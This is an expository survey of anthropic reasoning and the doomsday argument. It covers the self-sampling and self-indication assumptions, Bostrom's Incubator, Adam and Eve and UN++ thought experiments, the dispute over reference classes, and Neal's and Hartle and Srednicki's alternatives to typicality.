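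Carlsmith adds that nobody should be certain of SIA. If you give SIA an even chance of being right and would otherwise think the two theories equally likely, you end up about 75% confident in the larger universe, which makes the experiment well worth doing.

Adelstein offers a similar case in which archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of people like us lived in prehistory. A believer in SSA objects that we would then be surprisingly late, so the evidence must be wrong. This case is weaker than Carlsmith's because good archaeological evidence could overcome the odds SSA implies against the discovery. A quadrillion is about 8,500 times PRB's count of all births so far, so those odds are roughly 8,500 to 1.

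Adelstein's main argument is that anyone who rejects SIA must accept absurd predictions about chance events. Suppose a device will destroy the world if a number drawn at random from 1 to 50 is 47, and otherwise humanity will probably have an immense future. The chance of drawing 47 is 2%. If survival would make the total population a thousand times larger, the doomsday calculation raises that chance to about 95% before anyone has drawn the number, whereas SIA leaves it at 2%.

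SIA has surprising implications for the past. If a card game a century ago determined whether the universe would become infinite, SIA implies that you should believe the players were dealt whatever hands were needed to make it infinite, however unlikely. Adelstein thinks this is acceptable, because we often infer improbable past events from present evidence, whereas an event that has not happened yet cannot explain why we are here. Past and future events do differ in this way, and the prediction about the device is harder to accept than anything the presumptuous philosopher says. But we infer that Caesar crossed the Rubicon from specific records, while the inference about the card game relies only on your being alive.

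Adelstein also imagines an enormous number of eggs, each of which would hatch into a particular person. On one hypothesis they all hatch, and on the other only a few million do. If you have hatched, you seem to have excellent evidence for the first hypothesis. Adelstein argues that this would be obvious if everyone had spent a few seconds thinking inside their egg, and that those few seconds cannot matter. But they do seem to matter, because they turn merely possible people into actual people waiting to find out whether they will hatch, like Olum's pool of volunteers.

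In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) try to treat existence as evidence without favouring larger populations. They multiply the probability that someone exactly like Alice, an imagined reasoner, exists by the probability that Alice is the one selected from all observers. With M observers, the first probability is proportional to M and the second is 1/M, so the product is the same for every M of at least one. Alice's existence therefore shows only that the universe was likely to contain somebody.

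They direct the same criticism at full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), which uses only the first probability. Suppose Alice knows nothing about the chance that life arises on a suitable planet and thinks every power of ten equally likely, down to some tiny limit. FNC implies that her existence alone should make her 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in a thousand, even if she is in a prison cell and has never seen the sky.

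For the doomsday argument, Brewer and colleagues include Alice's birth rank in the description of her. Only one place in history fits that description, however many people follow, so a larger total no longer makes her existence more likely. The selection step still contributes 1/N, so the doomsday shift returns in full. They call the shift modest and say good evidence can easily outweigh it. They also accept that, by the same reasoning, the last human alive should lower her estimate of how many people came before her. But the shift is modest only when the totals are close together. Their rule also puts the chance of a 47 at about 95% when applied to Adelstein's device.

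## Bostrom's self-sampling assumption and its paradoxes, 2001 onwards

Adelstein imagined a device whose random number we could apparently guess from our birth rank. Bostrom had described several cases of the same kind long before, in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001). They were awkward for Bostrom, who had formulated the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and was defending it. He returned to them in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), which also proposes a repair.

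Bostrom meant SSA to replace Gott's statement that your location is "picked at random" from those of all intelligent observers. For any theory T and any property X, the rule is

P(you have X | T) = (observers in your class who have X if T is true) ÷ (all observers in your class if T is true)

If X is a particular birth rank and T is a total population of N people, the fraction is 1/N, which is the likelihood that produces the doomsday shift.

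The self-sampling assumption does not specify who belongs to the reference class or whether everyone in it counts equally. In the 2001 paper, Bostrom sets both questions aside by imagining a world whose only observers are fully self-aware humans with equal lifespans, and putting all of them in the class.

### The Dungeon and the Incubator

In the Dungeon, the whole world consists of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this but can't see the outside of their own cell. Under SSA, each should be 90% confident of being in a blue one.

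Most people Bostrom asked agreed, and he adds an argument from betting. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety win, whereas if they all toss a coin, about fifty do. This doesn't yet justify 90%, since prisoners who were absolutely certain of blue would also win ninety bets. But they would stake everything they owned to win a penny, and ten of them would lose it. Suppose each prisoner paid 95 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if their cell is blue. Together they would spend $95 and collect $90. If they valued the tickets at 80 cents and sold them at that price, they would take in $80 and pay out $90. The group avoids a guaranteed loss only if each prisoner values the ticket at 90 cents.

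This works even if nobody shuffled the prisoners and they have been in the same cells since the universe began, as long as they know nothing that would help them guess the colour. But as in Leslie's emerald story, the prisoners know the total but not their position, which is the reverse of the doomsday argument.

Bostrom designed the Incubator to close that gap. It works much like the story of God's coin toss. A machine creates one person in cell 1 of a hundred numbered cells and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person in each of the other 99 cells, and if it lands tails, the machine stops. You find yourself in one of the cells and know all this, but you don't know your cell's number.

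At this stage Bostrom puts the probability of tails at 50%, because the coin is fair. Under SSA, your chance of being in cell 1 is 100% if the coin landed tails and 1% if it landed heads. You then step outside and see that you are in cell 1:

P(tails | cell 1) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101 ≈ 99%

Bostrom shows that it is incoherent to give heads a probability of 50% both before and after you learn that you are in cell 1, even though somebody would have been in cell 1 either way. Before you look, you know that any number from 2 to 100 would prove that the coin landed heads. Since those discoveries would raise the probability of heads, finding that you are in cell 1 has to lower it.

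This proves that the two answers must differ, but it doesn't show which of them should be 50%. Under SIA, the probability of tails starts at 1/101 and rises to 50% when you see your number. The Incubator therefore supports the doomsday argument only for people who already reject SIA, as Bostrom does because of the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment.

SSA can also make people disagree about a coin toss when they all know how the experiment works. Suppose heads creates a group of ten people, tails creates a group of one, and a bookmaker exists either way. If the coin landed heads, ten of the eleven people are in the group, and if it landed tails, one of the two is. A member of the group should therefore put heads at 65%, and the bookmaker should put it at 15%.

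Bostrom calculates that neither side would expect to gain from betting against the other, even though they seem ideally placed to do so. Each member of the group would pay up to 55 cents if the coin landed heads in return for a dollar if it landed tails. The bookmaker would accept no less than 55 cents, because he has to allow for facing ten opponents after heads and only one after tails.

### Observations in a very large universe

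Bostrom's other argument for SSA is that cosmologists need something like it. The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. If a rival theory puts it at 3.1 kelvin, our measurements seem to refute that theory easily.

In a large enough universe, however, somebody makes every possible observation. Black holes emit random radiation, which has a minute chance of including a brain that seems to remember reading 2.7 on an instrument. If there are infinitely many black holes, this is certain to happen, even if the true temperature is 3.1. The evidence that somebody observed 2.7 is then equally probable whether the true temperature is 2.7 or 3.1, so no measurement could distinguish between the two theories.

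Bostrom's solution is to use the more specific evidence that we observed 2.7. Suppose one observer in a trillion would get this reading by accident if the rival theory were true, and nearly all would get it if the accepted theory were true. Under SSA, our reading is then about a trillion times as probable on the accepted theory.

The same reasoning explains what is wrong with a proposal that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann published in 1895. He suggested that the universe as a whole is disordered but some regions become orderly by chance, and that we live in one of them because life can't exist anywhere else. If he were right, small orderly regions would be vastly more common than large ones, and since a small one is enough for intelligent life, almost all observers would see far less order around them than we do.

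This is the best reason for accepting SSA or something close to it, but it supports less than the doomsday argument requires. The two theories about the temperature predict different fractions of observers getting each reading, and the comparison works even if both universes contain the same number of people. The Incubator and the doomsday argument depend on a difference in the number of people. Bostrom concludes that the scientific uses of SSA hold for a wide range of reference classes, whereas the paradoxical uses hold only for a rather special set.

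### Adam, Eve and the deer

In the first of Bostrom's troublesome cases, Adam and Eve are the only two people so far. They know that if Eve has a child, they will be expelled from Eden and will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry, because a pregnancy would make them the first two of billions of people, and being so early would be an astonishing coincidence.

Suppose that the chance of conceiving is one half by ordinary medical standards, and that a child would lead to two billion descendants. If Eve conceives, a random member of the human race has about one chance in a billion of being among the first two. If she doesn't, the chance is 1. So

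P(pregnancy | among the first two) = (1/2 × 10⁻⁹) ÷ (1/2 × 10⁻⁹ + 1/2 × 1) ≈ 10⁻⁹

Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, Eve should think her risk of pregnancy is one in a billion. Better medical knowledge would hardly affect this estimate, because it can only change her prior probability of pregnancy, which is one half.

The result requires the couple to be extremely sure that one child would lead to billions more people. If they allowed a 1% chance that the child would be the last human, the probability of pregnancy would be about one in 150, which is still far too low for a couple with an even chance of conceiving.

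Leslie rejected the serpent's conclusion, again arguing that the world is indeterministic. Bostrom replied that we can still ask what Eve should think if she knew the world was deterministic.

In the next story, Adam and Eve have a foolproof way of producing a child. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary chance of such a deer is one in ten thousand. But if no deer comes, they will have two billion descendants, which makes their being the first two humans a billion times less likely than if one does. The odds in favour of a deer are therefore about 100,000 to 1, so Adam can expect one without hunting. He could even expect a deer on ten mornings in a row, but only if they would otherwise have around 10⁴⁰ descendants.

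Eve's card trick works in the same way. Adam shuffles a pack in the morning, and later the couple resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top. They can then be nearly certain that the queen is on top, as if they had influenced a shuffle that was already over.

Another of Bostrom's characters, Quantum Joe, is alone in the universe with a device that produces a random digit. Any digit except zero will set off a machine that makes ten thousand clones of Joe. A zero will destroy the machine, and Joe will be the only observer who ever exists. Under quantum physics, zero has a 10% chance, but under SSA Joe should be 99.9% sure that the digit will be zero.

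This seems to break the Principal Principle, a rule named by the philosopher David Lewis, under which your confidence in an event should match its chance if you know that chance. The rule has an exception for people with further relevant information, such as someone who has already seen the result. Bostrom thinks the exception covers Joe because Joe knows his place in the order of observers. The comparison is strained because someone who has seen the result has learned something that depends on it, whereas Joe was already the first observer before the device ran.

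Leslie could again reply that nothing has yet settled which digit Joe's device will produce. That reply does not work for a more recent case from Schwarz, in which a machine will destroy humanity if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and secure humanity's survival for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has been able to measure the digit, but it already has a definite value. If we start by treating the two possibilities as equally likely and then take our early birth rank into account, we should conclude that the digit is almost certainly even and that the machine will destroy us. We would have learned something about a constant of nature by building a machine and considering when we were born.

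### A government that threatens to create people

Adam's hunting methods are far-fetched, so Bostrom added a case that we might one day be able to carry out. In 2100 an all-powerful and completely stable world government, UN++, learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements. Each burst has a 90% chance of happening. The government resolves that for each burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by some large factor.

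If the factor is 1,000, each burst makes our early birth rank a thousand times less likely. The odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a burst become 9 to 1,000, and its probability falls from 90% to 0.9%. If there are ten possible bursts and they are independent, the chance that none of them happens rises from one in ten billion to 91%, so the government's resolution appears to have protected it from distant explosions.

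Whether UN++ should adopt such a plan depends on the theory of rational choice. If you should choose the action that would be the best news about the world, UN++ should adopt the plan, because adopting it would be a sign that the bursts won't come. If you should consider only what your actions cause, the plan looks useless. Bostrom adds that if the bursts failed to come for long enough, that might count as proof of a causal influence. UN++ would then have reason to adopt the plan only if it already expected to do so.

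### Why Adam has no special powers

Bostrom denies that any of these characters can influence deer, cards or explosions. SSA gives Adam a reason to expect a deer, but that doesn't mean one will come. Someone outside the reference class who knew the same facts about the world would put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand, whatever Adam had resolved.

If we pretend that Adam and Eve really lived but never tried the plan, we can ask what would have happened if they had. We imagine a world with the same laws of nature and the same deer in the same places, changing only Adam's intention, and find that no deer comes. Adam can follow this reasoning but can't use it, because it relies on knowing that many people were born after him, and he doesn't know whether anyone will be. For Adam, making the plan is evidence that a deer will come, but doesn't cause it to come, just as a falling barometer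 is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it.

UN++ is harder to dismiss, because we might have the power to set it up. Bostrom replies that if we accept SSA, we should think it extremely unlikely that we will ever do so. If UN++ carried out its plan, either a whole series of expected bursts would fail to happen or we would turn out to be among the very first of an astronomical number of people, and both outcomes are very improbable under SSA.

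This answer also has a strange implication. We would be using our place in history to predict a political decision instead of explosions. In the example with ten bursts, our birth rank would reduce the odds that UN++ ever adopts the plan by a factor of about nine billion.

Bostrom defends Adam's reasoning as he defended the Cro-Magnon's, by pointing out how unusual Adam's position is. He compares Adam to the ten prisoners in red cells, who also reasoned correctly. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the number of prisoners is fixed while the number of Adam's descendants depends on whether the deer appears.

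Ćirković is less worried about apparent influence on the past. Stories about such influence usually become contradictory when somebody uses it to remove its own cause, as when a time traveller kills an ancestor. He argues that this can't happen in the SSA cases, because the earlier event doesn't remove anything the later one needs. That may show that the stories are consistent, but it doesn't give Adam a reason to stay at home and wait for a deer.

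Bostrom's defence answers the charge of magic but doesn't make Adam's confidence reasonable, and Bostrom still calls the advice to Adam and Eve "deeply counterintuitive". It is also hard to dismiss Adam's reasoning and accept the doomsday argument, because both use the same calculation. Adam infers from his early birth rank that a deer will appear and prevent a large population, and we are supposed to infer from our own rank that something else will prevent one.

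### Dividing observers into moments

SIA would leave Eve's risk at one half and the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand, but Bostrom had rejected SIA. His own solution in *Anthropic Bias* is to divide each life into observer-moments, brief stretches of one observer's experience. Under the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all observer-moments in its reference class.

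Suppose the only person who ever exists spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another, and has such severe amnesia that he never knows how long he has been there. SSA doesn't help him work out which room he is in, because he is the only observer. Two thirds of his moments are in the first room, so under SSSA he should at any time be two-thirds confident of being there. The length of a moment makes no difference as long as all moments are equally long.

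Counting observer-moments also accounts for differences between observers. *Forecast for the Next Eon* points out that it is hard to predict how long future observers will live or how fast they will process information. Changes in either simply alter the total number of observer-moments.

Moving from observers to moments does not remove the doomsday shift, as Ćirković notes. Removing it requires a further step, which Bostrom illustrates with a two-room version of the Incubator. The same step works for a hundred cells. Suppose everyone spends one hour not knowing their cell number and one hour knowing it, and each hour counts as one moment. Suppose also that you have just seen that you are in cell 1.

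| Reference class of your present moment | Share of the class that knows it is in cell 1, if tails | Same share, if heads | Probability of tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All observer-moments | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 | 99% |
| Only moments that know they are in cell 1 | 1 in 1 | 1 in 1 | 50% |

In the second row, your discovery is equally probable whichever way the coin landed, so the shift disappears. In Eden, Eve's present moment can similarly share a class with other moments at which nobody knows whether she will conceive. This leaves her descendants out of the calculation and returns her risk to one half. The doomsday argument fails in the same way if people who already know that humanity had a long future are in a different class from us.

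Bostrom had earlier argued that Bayes' theorem forces you to 99%, so he has to explain why you may change reference classes when you see your number. He answers that you lose some of your earlier evidence when you learn the number. During the first hour you knew "this is a moment of ignorance", but during the second that is no longer true, and "this" refers to a different moment. The usual rule for updating applies when you only gain information, so Bostrom thinks it doesn't apply here.

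The explanation is consistent, but the change of mind would lose you money. During the first hour you would be willing to pay 99 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin landed tails, with a refund if you turned out not to be in cell 1. An hour later, having come out of cell 1, you would sell the ticket for 50 cents. You would lose 49 cents however the coin had landed, and you could have predicted this from the start.

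The narrow class in the second row would also ruin the argument about the background radiation. If our class contains only moments with a reading of 2.7, everyone in it gets that reading on either theory, so the reading is not evidence for one theory over the other. Bostrom therefore needs classes broad enough to include astronomers with different readings, yet narrow enough to separate Eve from her descendants. He suggests that the descendants differ in a relevant way because they know that she conceived.

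Critics have found this too convenient. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) objects that dividing observers by time leads to seemingly arbitrary boundaries. If we can keep dividing until every distinct thought has its own class, this kind of reasoning becomes useless. *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning* (2008) calls the method "somewhat ad-hoc", because Bostrom built it from examples and attempts to solve paradoxes as they appeared. The physicist Don Page, one of Kopf's co-authors in 1994, accepts SSSA in *Typicality Defended* (2007) but argues for a single class containing all observer-moments.

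*The Noonday Argument* (2021) argues that observer-moments make the problem worse. If you are one of 10¹¹ humans, your chance of being this particular one is tiny, but if you are the only observer and have imagined the rest, you could hardly have been anyone else. Typicality therefore seems to support solipsism, the view that only your own mind exists. Under SSSA, the same reasoning counts against even your own past and future, because if they exist, you were unlikely to find yourself at exactly this point in your life.

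We can avoid this by describing the solipsist's experience in equal detail. A lone mind could have imagined being the first human or the 10⁵⁰th, so its imagining your particular life is improbable too. This response seems right, and it shows how much the answer can depend on whether we describe the rival hypotheses in the same detail.

On the book's website, the *Anthropic Preprint Archive*, Bostrom says he does not think the doomsday argument is valid and refers readers to the chapter on SSSA. Under the approach in that chapter, people may avoid the conclusion but don't have to. Bostrom expects the choice of reference class to remain partly subjective, much as reasonable people can start from different priors. Someone who keeps all observer-moments in one class and accepts the serpent's advice breaks none of his rules and still gets the doomsday shift.

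## Who counts as "any human"? The reference class dispute, 2002 to 2026

Bostrom leaves people some freedom to choose their own reference class, and the choice can make the forecast several times longer or shorter. Gott's rule gives even odds that at least as many births lie ahead as behind. If the class includes all 117 billion humans born so far, and births continue at 130 million a year, that means even odds of lasting at least about 900 more years. But you could start counting in 1650, or include earlier species of the genus *Homo*. Nobody knows how many of those there were, but if their population averaged half a million over two million years, with 40 births a year per 1,000 individuals, they would add 40 billion births.

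| Class | Births so far | Time until as many again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genus *Homo* | 157 billion | 1,200 years |
| *Homo sapiens* | 117 billion | 900 years |
| People born since 1650 | 22.6 billion | 170 years |
| People born since 1950 | 9.2 billion | 70 years |

These estimates contradict each other, because every human born from now on will belong to all four classes. Gott's rule gives an even chance that fewer than 22.6 billion more people will be born if you count from 1650, but only a 16% chance if you count all of *Homo sapiens*.

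Other classes could end without anyone dying early. Suppose a million people have heard of the doomsday argument and another 50,000 hear of it each year. By the argument's reasoning, this class has an even chance of gaining its last member within 20 years, perhaps because everyone has lost interest. The class of humans could also end harmlessly if we exclude much-altered descendants, as Leslie was willing to do.

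The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the general problem in 1949. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which class we use. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes him but argues that this is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities and no event has a single true one. Insurers can still choose between classes, because claims records show which ways of classifying drivers predict accidents well, but we have no such records for intelligent species.

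### Small changes and large ones

Leslie's version of the argument starts from your own prior, which makes it less sensitive to where the reference class begins. In Bostrom's example, the total number of humans, N, is either 200 billion, with a prior of 5%, or 200 trillion. If the class also contains E others, and E is the same however long humanity lasts, your chance of being the human with your birth rank is 1/(N + E) instead of 1/N.

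| Who is in the class | Probability of the smaller total |
| --- | --- |
| People born since 1650 | 99.0% |
| All humans | 98.1% |
| All humans and 40 billion earlier *Homo* | 97.8% |
| All humans and 10 trillion others | 52% |
| All humans and a quadrillion others | 6% |
| The first 200 billion humans only, because later ones are too altered to count | 5% |

Including Neanderthals in the reference class hardly changes the doomsday shift here, but including enough animals removes nearly all of it. Excluding altered descendants removes the shift completely if the class is the same size in both futures.

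Even a reference class that includes every past, present and future observer needs a boundary, because someone has to decide what counts as an observer. Such a class also produces strange evidence about other minds. Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, considers the theory that bacteria are intelligent. There are about 10²¹ times as many bacteria on Earth as humans. If they were all observers, you would almost certainly have been a bacterium, so SSA multiplies the odds against the theory by 10²¹. The theory is surely false, but we know this from studying bacteria, and the fact that we are not bacteria adds no further evidence.

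The other extreme is the class of observers with exactly your evidence. It fails for the same reason as Bostrom's class of moments with the same temperature reading, which is that everyone in it has the evidence whichever theory is true. Neal (2006) points out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that such a class might consist entirely of people misled by the same faulty measurement.

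### Simpson's latitudes

The physicist Fergus Simpson thinks we can use many classes at once. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson 2016) ranks people by latitude of birth, starting from the South Pole. Simpson, who was born at about 56°N, imagines knowing nothing about the world north of his birthplace. He could count himself as a human, a European, a Briton, a Scot or a baby born in a particular hospital. He argues that within each class, the number of people born south of him is a reasonable estimate of the number born north of him, so different classes give different estimates.

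Simpson's own birthplace is an unlucky example. Only about 1% of the world's people live north of 56°N, so for the class of all humans this estimate is roughly a hundred times too high. Much as Bostrom did with the Cro-Magnon, Simpson accepts that the method misleads a few people in exceptional positions. If you ranked yourself in 50 independent ways, you would probably be extreme in one. This is fair, but nested classes such as Britons and Europeans are not independent. A person born unusually far north for a Briton was also born far north for a European, so using several of these classes adds little.

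The analogy also leaves out the conflict between classes in time. The class of people born since 1650 and the class of all humans will end with the same person, so the two can give conflicting estimates of how many people are still to be born. Estimates for Scotland and the world can both be right, because the most northerly Scot and the most northerly human are different people. A closer parallel would count only the people born between the Mediterranean and Scotland, and use that number to estimate how many were born farther north.

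Simpson calls this a fallacy because it counts from a landmark chosen for being recent. He also rejects counting from the invention of nuclear weapons. We know which landmarks we have just passed but not which ones are just ahead, so choosing recent ones biases the forecast towards an early end. Avoiding recent landmarks is good advice, and it rules out the most alarming estimates. But it doesn't tell us where to start counting, since we also chose the origin of *Homo sapiens* as a landmark in hindsight.

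Simpson offers a second defence, intended to work even under SIA. It represents civilisations as many urns and their observers as balls, numbered from 1 upwards in each urn. Someone pours all the urns together and draws a single ball. A low number suggests that most urns held few balls, since urns with many balls would have filled the mixture with high numbers.

Simpson assumes that the sizes of civilisations follow a Pareto distribution, which is often used to model city sizes, and that their minimum size is unknown. For someone with birth rank r, the probability of N total births is then r/N², which is Gott's rule again. With 100 billion past births and 140 million more a year, he calculates a 13% chance that humanity will die out before 2100, or about 0.2% a year.

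SIA makes no difference to this result because Simpson treats the total number of observers in the universe as independent of the average size of a civilisation, so if civilisations are larger, there must be fewer of them. But if the number of civilisations were the same whether they tend to last or not, longer-lasting ones would mean more observers. SIA would then raise the probability that civilisations last by exactly enough to cancel the evidence from our low rank. This second assumption seems more natural, because it is hard to see why the later success of civilisations should affect how many planets they arise on.

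### Neal's reversed argument

Neal thinks the doomsday argument's dependence on a reference class is enough to show that it is wrong. Bostrom had compared choosing a class to choosing a prior. Neal replies that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts. He argues that if we would include apes in the class once they proved clever enough, the doomsday argument would make our chance of colonising the Galaxy depend on research into whether apes can learn language.

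Neal suggests that the reference class could consist of intellectual communities instead of individuals, since it is communities that have discussed the doomsday argument. There were many in the past, when people lived in isolation, and modern communications have merged them into one. If civilisation collapsed there would be many again, but a civilisation able to colonise the Galaxy would probably stay in contact and remain one community. A galactic future would therefore contain fewer communities, and doomsday reasoning would make it more likely.

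Neal also applies the argument in reverse, to the past. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill everyone, and will strike the side of the Earth opposite South Georgia, a remote island where you live alone. The shock wave will reach you last, so you know your death rank, counting from the end, is 1. You don't know exactly how many people came before you. If the total number of people who ever live is N, your chance of having that rank is 1/N, so you should shift your beliefs towards fewer people having lived before you. Neal says you should begin to take seriously the idea that the historical and archaeological records are wrong.

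The shift is smaller than this suggests. If you gave one chance in a million to the idea that only 8 billion people have ever lived, and that the other 109 billion are an invention, your death rank would multiply the odds by 117/8, raising the chance to about 15 in a million. Brewer and colleagues, who accept the reversed argument, also reply that we know far more about past populations than about future ones, and that the last survivor could hardly be sure of being the last. These points weaken the objection, but it is still hard to see why where an asteroid lands should be evidence about the population of ancient China.

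In another of Neal's examples, you live in a Himalayan village of 100 people and learn from visitors that it is the highest in the world. You think the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. By the doomsday reasoning, being among the 100 highest people makes the smaller population a thousand times as likely as the larger. Simpson would say the villagers are among the few people for whom the method has to fail, but they know they are at the extreme. Like Caves, who picked out the oldest dogs, they have information that makes the method's average success rate a poor guide to their own case.

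Neal then asks whether two people who share all their information would agree. In his example, intelligent beings live inside stars. There are 1,000 of them under both theories being compared, but only 10 humans under the first theory and 1,000 under the second. Every human has a different star-being as a companion.

A human who uses the class of humans learns nothing from having a companion, since every human has one. A star-being who uses the class of star-beings finds having a companion a hundred times as likely on the second theory. They know the same facts, but the human thinks the theories equally likely while the star-being favours the second by 100 to 1. If both use a class that contains everybody, they agree on odds of about 50 to 1. A believer in SSA who rejects SIA therefore needs a class that includes anyone they might share evidence with. This pushes them towards the class of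 all observers, which includes bacteria.

### Dropping the class

Neal's own method, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), doesn't use a reference class. You take everything you remember, including trivial details such as your opinion of rice pudding, and calculate how probable it is, under each theory, that someone with exactly those memories exists. You don't use the fact that this person is you.

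For the doomsday argument, begin with the ordinary probability P₀(N) that there will be N humans in total. Your memories include your birth rank R. If N is less than R, nobody has that rank and the probability that somebody with your memories exists is zero. If N is at least R, exactly one person has it, and there is some minute probability ε that this person also has all your other memories. People born later can't match, because they have the wrong rank. So the likelihood is ε for every total of at least R, and Bayes' theorem gives

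P(N | your memories) = ε × P₀(N) ÷ (the sum of ε × P₀(n) over all totals n ≥ R) = P₀(N) ÷ (the sum of P₀(n) over all totals n ≥ R).

The ε cancels, and there is no factor of 1/N. You rule out the totals that are too small and keep the probabilities of the rest in the same proportions. In Bostrom's example, the probability of the smaller total stays at 5%.

FNC gives the same answer as SIA and SSA combined, but without using a reference class. Neal shows that when SIA and SSA are combined, the choice of reference class doesn't matter as long as the class includes everyone who might have had your evidence. The size of the class cancels, leaving only the number of people with your evidence.

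Neal describes a sailor who visits a woman in each of two ports to show that existence can be evidence. The sailor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he has one child, with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he has not read. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman. You are his child, and you have not read the guidebook either. Your mother had a 50% chance of having a child if the coin landed heads and a 100% chance if it landed tails, so the probability that you are an only child is one third. If you then learn that your port comes first, the probability rises to one half, because you would have been born either way.

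Someone who ignored the evidence of their own birth would start with a probability of one half and raise it to two thirds after reading the guidebook. This is a small version of the doomsday argument, and it is clearly wrong here. But Leslie could accept Neal's answer and still reject SIA, because your mother, like Olum's volunteers, would have been there to notice if she had been left out.

### The cost in a very large universe

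FNC can lead to conclusions as presumptuous as SIA's. If two theories differ only in the size of the universe, it favours the larger one in proportion to its size, as Bostrom's philosopher did. Neal admits that most people find such confidence unreasonable. He replies that we have no good way to assign priors to universes of different sizes, so we can't trust our sense that the result is wrong.

Within our Galaxy, FNC favours more observers only up to a point. If the Galaxy were full of technological species, one of them would probably have settled on Earth or made itself known, and nobody would have your memories of an apparently empty sky. In Neal's simple model, your existence is most probable when, on average, one other species would have interfered with it.

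The problem is worse if the universe is large enough to contain copies of you. If each of M observers has an independent probability ε of having your memories, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)^M. While M × ε is tiny, this grows in proportion to M. Once M × ε is large, it is practically 1 on every theory. There is still no doomsday shift, but your memories, including those of experimental results, no longer favour any theory over another.

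Neal estimates how large a universe would have to be to contain a copy of you with all your memories. A brain has around 10¹¹ neurons, and if each stored just one bit, there would be 2^(10¹¹) possible sets of memories, a number with about 30 billion digits. Even on generous assumptions, the observable universe has room for perhaps 10⁴² observers, so there is effectively no chance that it contains a copy of you. But in an infinite universe everybody has infinitely many copies, and we can't use FNC to infer the temperature of the background radiation. Neal advises ignoring the problem for now, as everyone does in daily life. That is reasonable for everyday decisions, but less so for a cosmologist choosing between theories of an infinite universe.

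Simpson objects to the use of exact memories in a finite universe too. If all you know about a lottery is that 6, 17, 24, 29, 33 and 36 once came up, you shouldn't conclude that there have been many draws. Those numbers would be evidence of many draws only if you had chosen them in advance. The comparison works against FNC if your memories are like the result of one draw that somebody reported to you. But nobody chose your memories to report, so we again have to ask whether we should treat ourselves as a random sample.

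### Hartle and Srednicki against typicality

The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki reached a position close to Neal's by asking what our data are. In *Are We Typical?* (2007), they imagine two theories about life in the solar system, one in which Jupiter's atmosphere is full of intelligent "jovians" who far outnumber humans, and one in which there are no jovians. Hartle and Srednicki think it absurd to reject the first theory, without looking at Jupiter, because it would make humans unusual.

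If there are H humans and J jovians, anyone who assumes we are typical multiplies the probability of the first theory by H/(H + J). Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy because, as Greenberg had also objected, nobody picked us at random. They add that it would plainly be wrong to square the factor because both of them are human. Humans noticed that they existed and counted themselves, and would have done so whether or not there were jovians.

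Brian Lacki, an astronomer, remarks in *The Noonday Argument* that the jovian example could count as a success for typicality, since nobody lives on Jupiter. But assuming that we are typical can also lead to the opposite conclusion. In 1698 Christiaan Huygens reasoned that Earth was a typical planet, so other planets probably had inhabitants too. Because a typical planet is different from a typical observer, even people who agree that we are typical have to specify what we are typical of.

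Hartle and Srednicki replace typicality with the probability that our data exist at least once. They illustrate this with a universe that goes through a series of cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose there are 100 cycles, and one theory makes them all red while the other makes only one red. If observers are so rare that the 100 cycles probably contain none, seeing red favours the all-red theory by about 100 to 1. If every cycle has observers, somebody sees red on both theories, so your seeing red doesn't favour either one.

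Don Page thinks the second result is a mistake. In *Typicality Defended* he agrees that no random process selected us but says we should calculate as though one had. He requires the probabilities that each theory assigns to all the possible observations to add up to 1. Suppose a theory says one region contains an observer who sees D₁ and 999 regions contain observers who see D₂. Both observations certainly exist, so their probabilities of existing add up to 2. But you make only one of them, and Page gives D₁ a probability of 0.001 and D₂ a probability of 0.999. Seeing red in the universe of cycles would then favour the all-red theory by 100 to 1, however common observers are.

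*Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) raises a similar objection, using laboratories as the example. If an experiment has probability ε of giving a misleading result, and L laboratories perform it, the chance that at least one gets that result is 1 − (1 − ε)^L. The paper argues that under Hartle and Srednicki's rule, building a second laboratory would make the first one's result less conclusive, and science would come to an end.

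Page's objection is sound only in a universe large enough to contain exact copies of all our records. Hartle and Srednicki define our data as everything humanity knows, down to the description of every leaf, so a second laboratory on Earth would only add to the data. A misleading result elsewhere matters only if it comes with an exact copy of all our other records. Their rule, like Neal's, therefore works in any universe too small to contain such copies. They accept that in a larger universe, theories that all make our data certain to exist somewhere would be indistinguishable.

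Page's rule doesn't settle the doomsday argument by itself. It gives each of N people a probability of 1/N, but a believer in SIA can accept that and still cancel the shift, as Page and his co-authors did in 1994. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) takes a position between the two sides. It argues that we can't assume we are typical, but that we also can't ignore the question, because whether we are typical affects what theories predict.

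### The Noonday Argument

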